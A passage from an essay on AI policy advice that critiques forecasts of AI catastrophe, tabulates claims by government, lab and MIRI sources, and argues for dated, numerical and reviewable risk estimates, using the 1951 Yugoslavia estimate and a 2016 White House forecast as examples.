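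Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is also very hard to test before it is too late. If a new method appeared to work, its supporters could count it as evidence against the forecast, while Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the method was not remotely like current techniques. The forecast also presents one end of a wide range of opinion as if it were certain. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is alarming, but far from certainty. The 2025 International AI Safety Report handled the disagreement better. It reported that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it less likely but serious enough to deserve attention.

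| Claim | Type | Present limit stated as permanent | Measurement taken for the property | Remedy offered before testing | Consensus without its spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' inner workings are poorly understood (White House) | Description | No | No | No | No |
| Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold (Anthropic) | Description | No | Partly | No remedy offered | No consensus claimed |
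| Developers should agree on limits based on perplexity (OpenAI) | Policy inference and remedy | No | Partly | Yes | No consensus claimed |
| Training probably did not produce hidden, pervasive misalignment (Anthropic) | Description | No | Partly | No | No consensus claimed |
| Alignment cannot be solved in time without a halt (MIRI) | Forecast | No | No | Yes, the halt | No consensus claimed, but a wide range of opinion left out |

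None of the five repeats JASON's mistake of declaring something permanently impossible. The more common risk now is mistaking a measurement for the property it is meant to measure, because so much of the advice consists of test results.

### How to write a claim that can be checked

An adviser can avoid most of these faults by stating the date of the claim, the class of systems it covers, its probability, the result that would overturn it and the date of the next review. The date and the class of systems prevent confusion like that over Anthropic's research threshold. Mowshowitz found that the biology assessment did not say what result would overturn its claim. Setting a review date makes someone responsible for noticing when the facts have changed.

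Holdren and Smith's forecast that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years shows how this works. In the survey that the White House report cited, a straight line between the 10% chance by 2022 and the 50% chance by 2040 reaches about 41% in 2036. Allowing for the respondents' optimism, Holdren and Smith might reasonably have lowered this to 25%. They could then have written:

> As of October 2016, no single AI system can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. We think there is about a 25% chance that one will by October 2036. Expert estimates range from 2030 to centuries away. We will raise our estimate if one method begins to do work that used to need several, or if systems start to apply what they have learned to new kinds of tasks. We will review the estimate every two years.

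The two warning signs are among the White House report's milestones, but the National Science and Technology Council didn't say how its forecast should change if they appeared. With this version, officials would have found both signs in the October 2020 review and had to raise their estimate two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Is careful advice too complicated to use?

The objection is that a minister may have five minutes for a subject and needs to know what to do. Holdren and Smith's claim fits in one sentence, but the new version takes a paragraph. A page of qualifications can hide the main point, and it lets advisers avoid blame by pointing to a caveat afterwards. Officials also tend to cut the qualifications, as NSCAI did with the comments on data and bias.

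A numerical probability is shorter than a vague hedge and harder to misread. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Very unlikely" has the same problem. On the scale that American intelligence agencies have used since 2015, it means anything from 5% to 20%. If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the chance of early general AI is above 10%, a minister who reads "very unlikely" can't tell whether to adopt it, but one who reads "25%" can. A single probability can suggest more precision than anyone has, so an adviser may prefer a range such as 15% to 35%, which would lead to the same decision here as 25%.

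The rest of the detail can go further down the page, provided the number stays in the main sentence.
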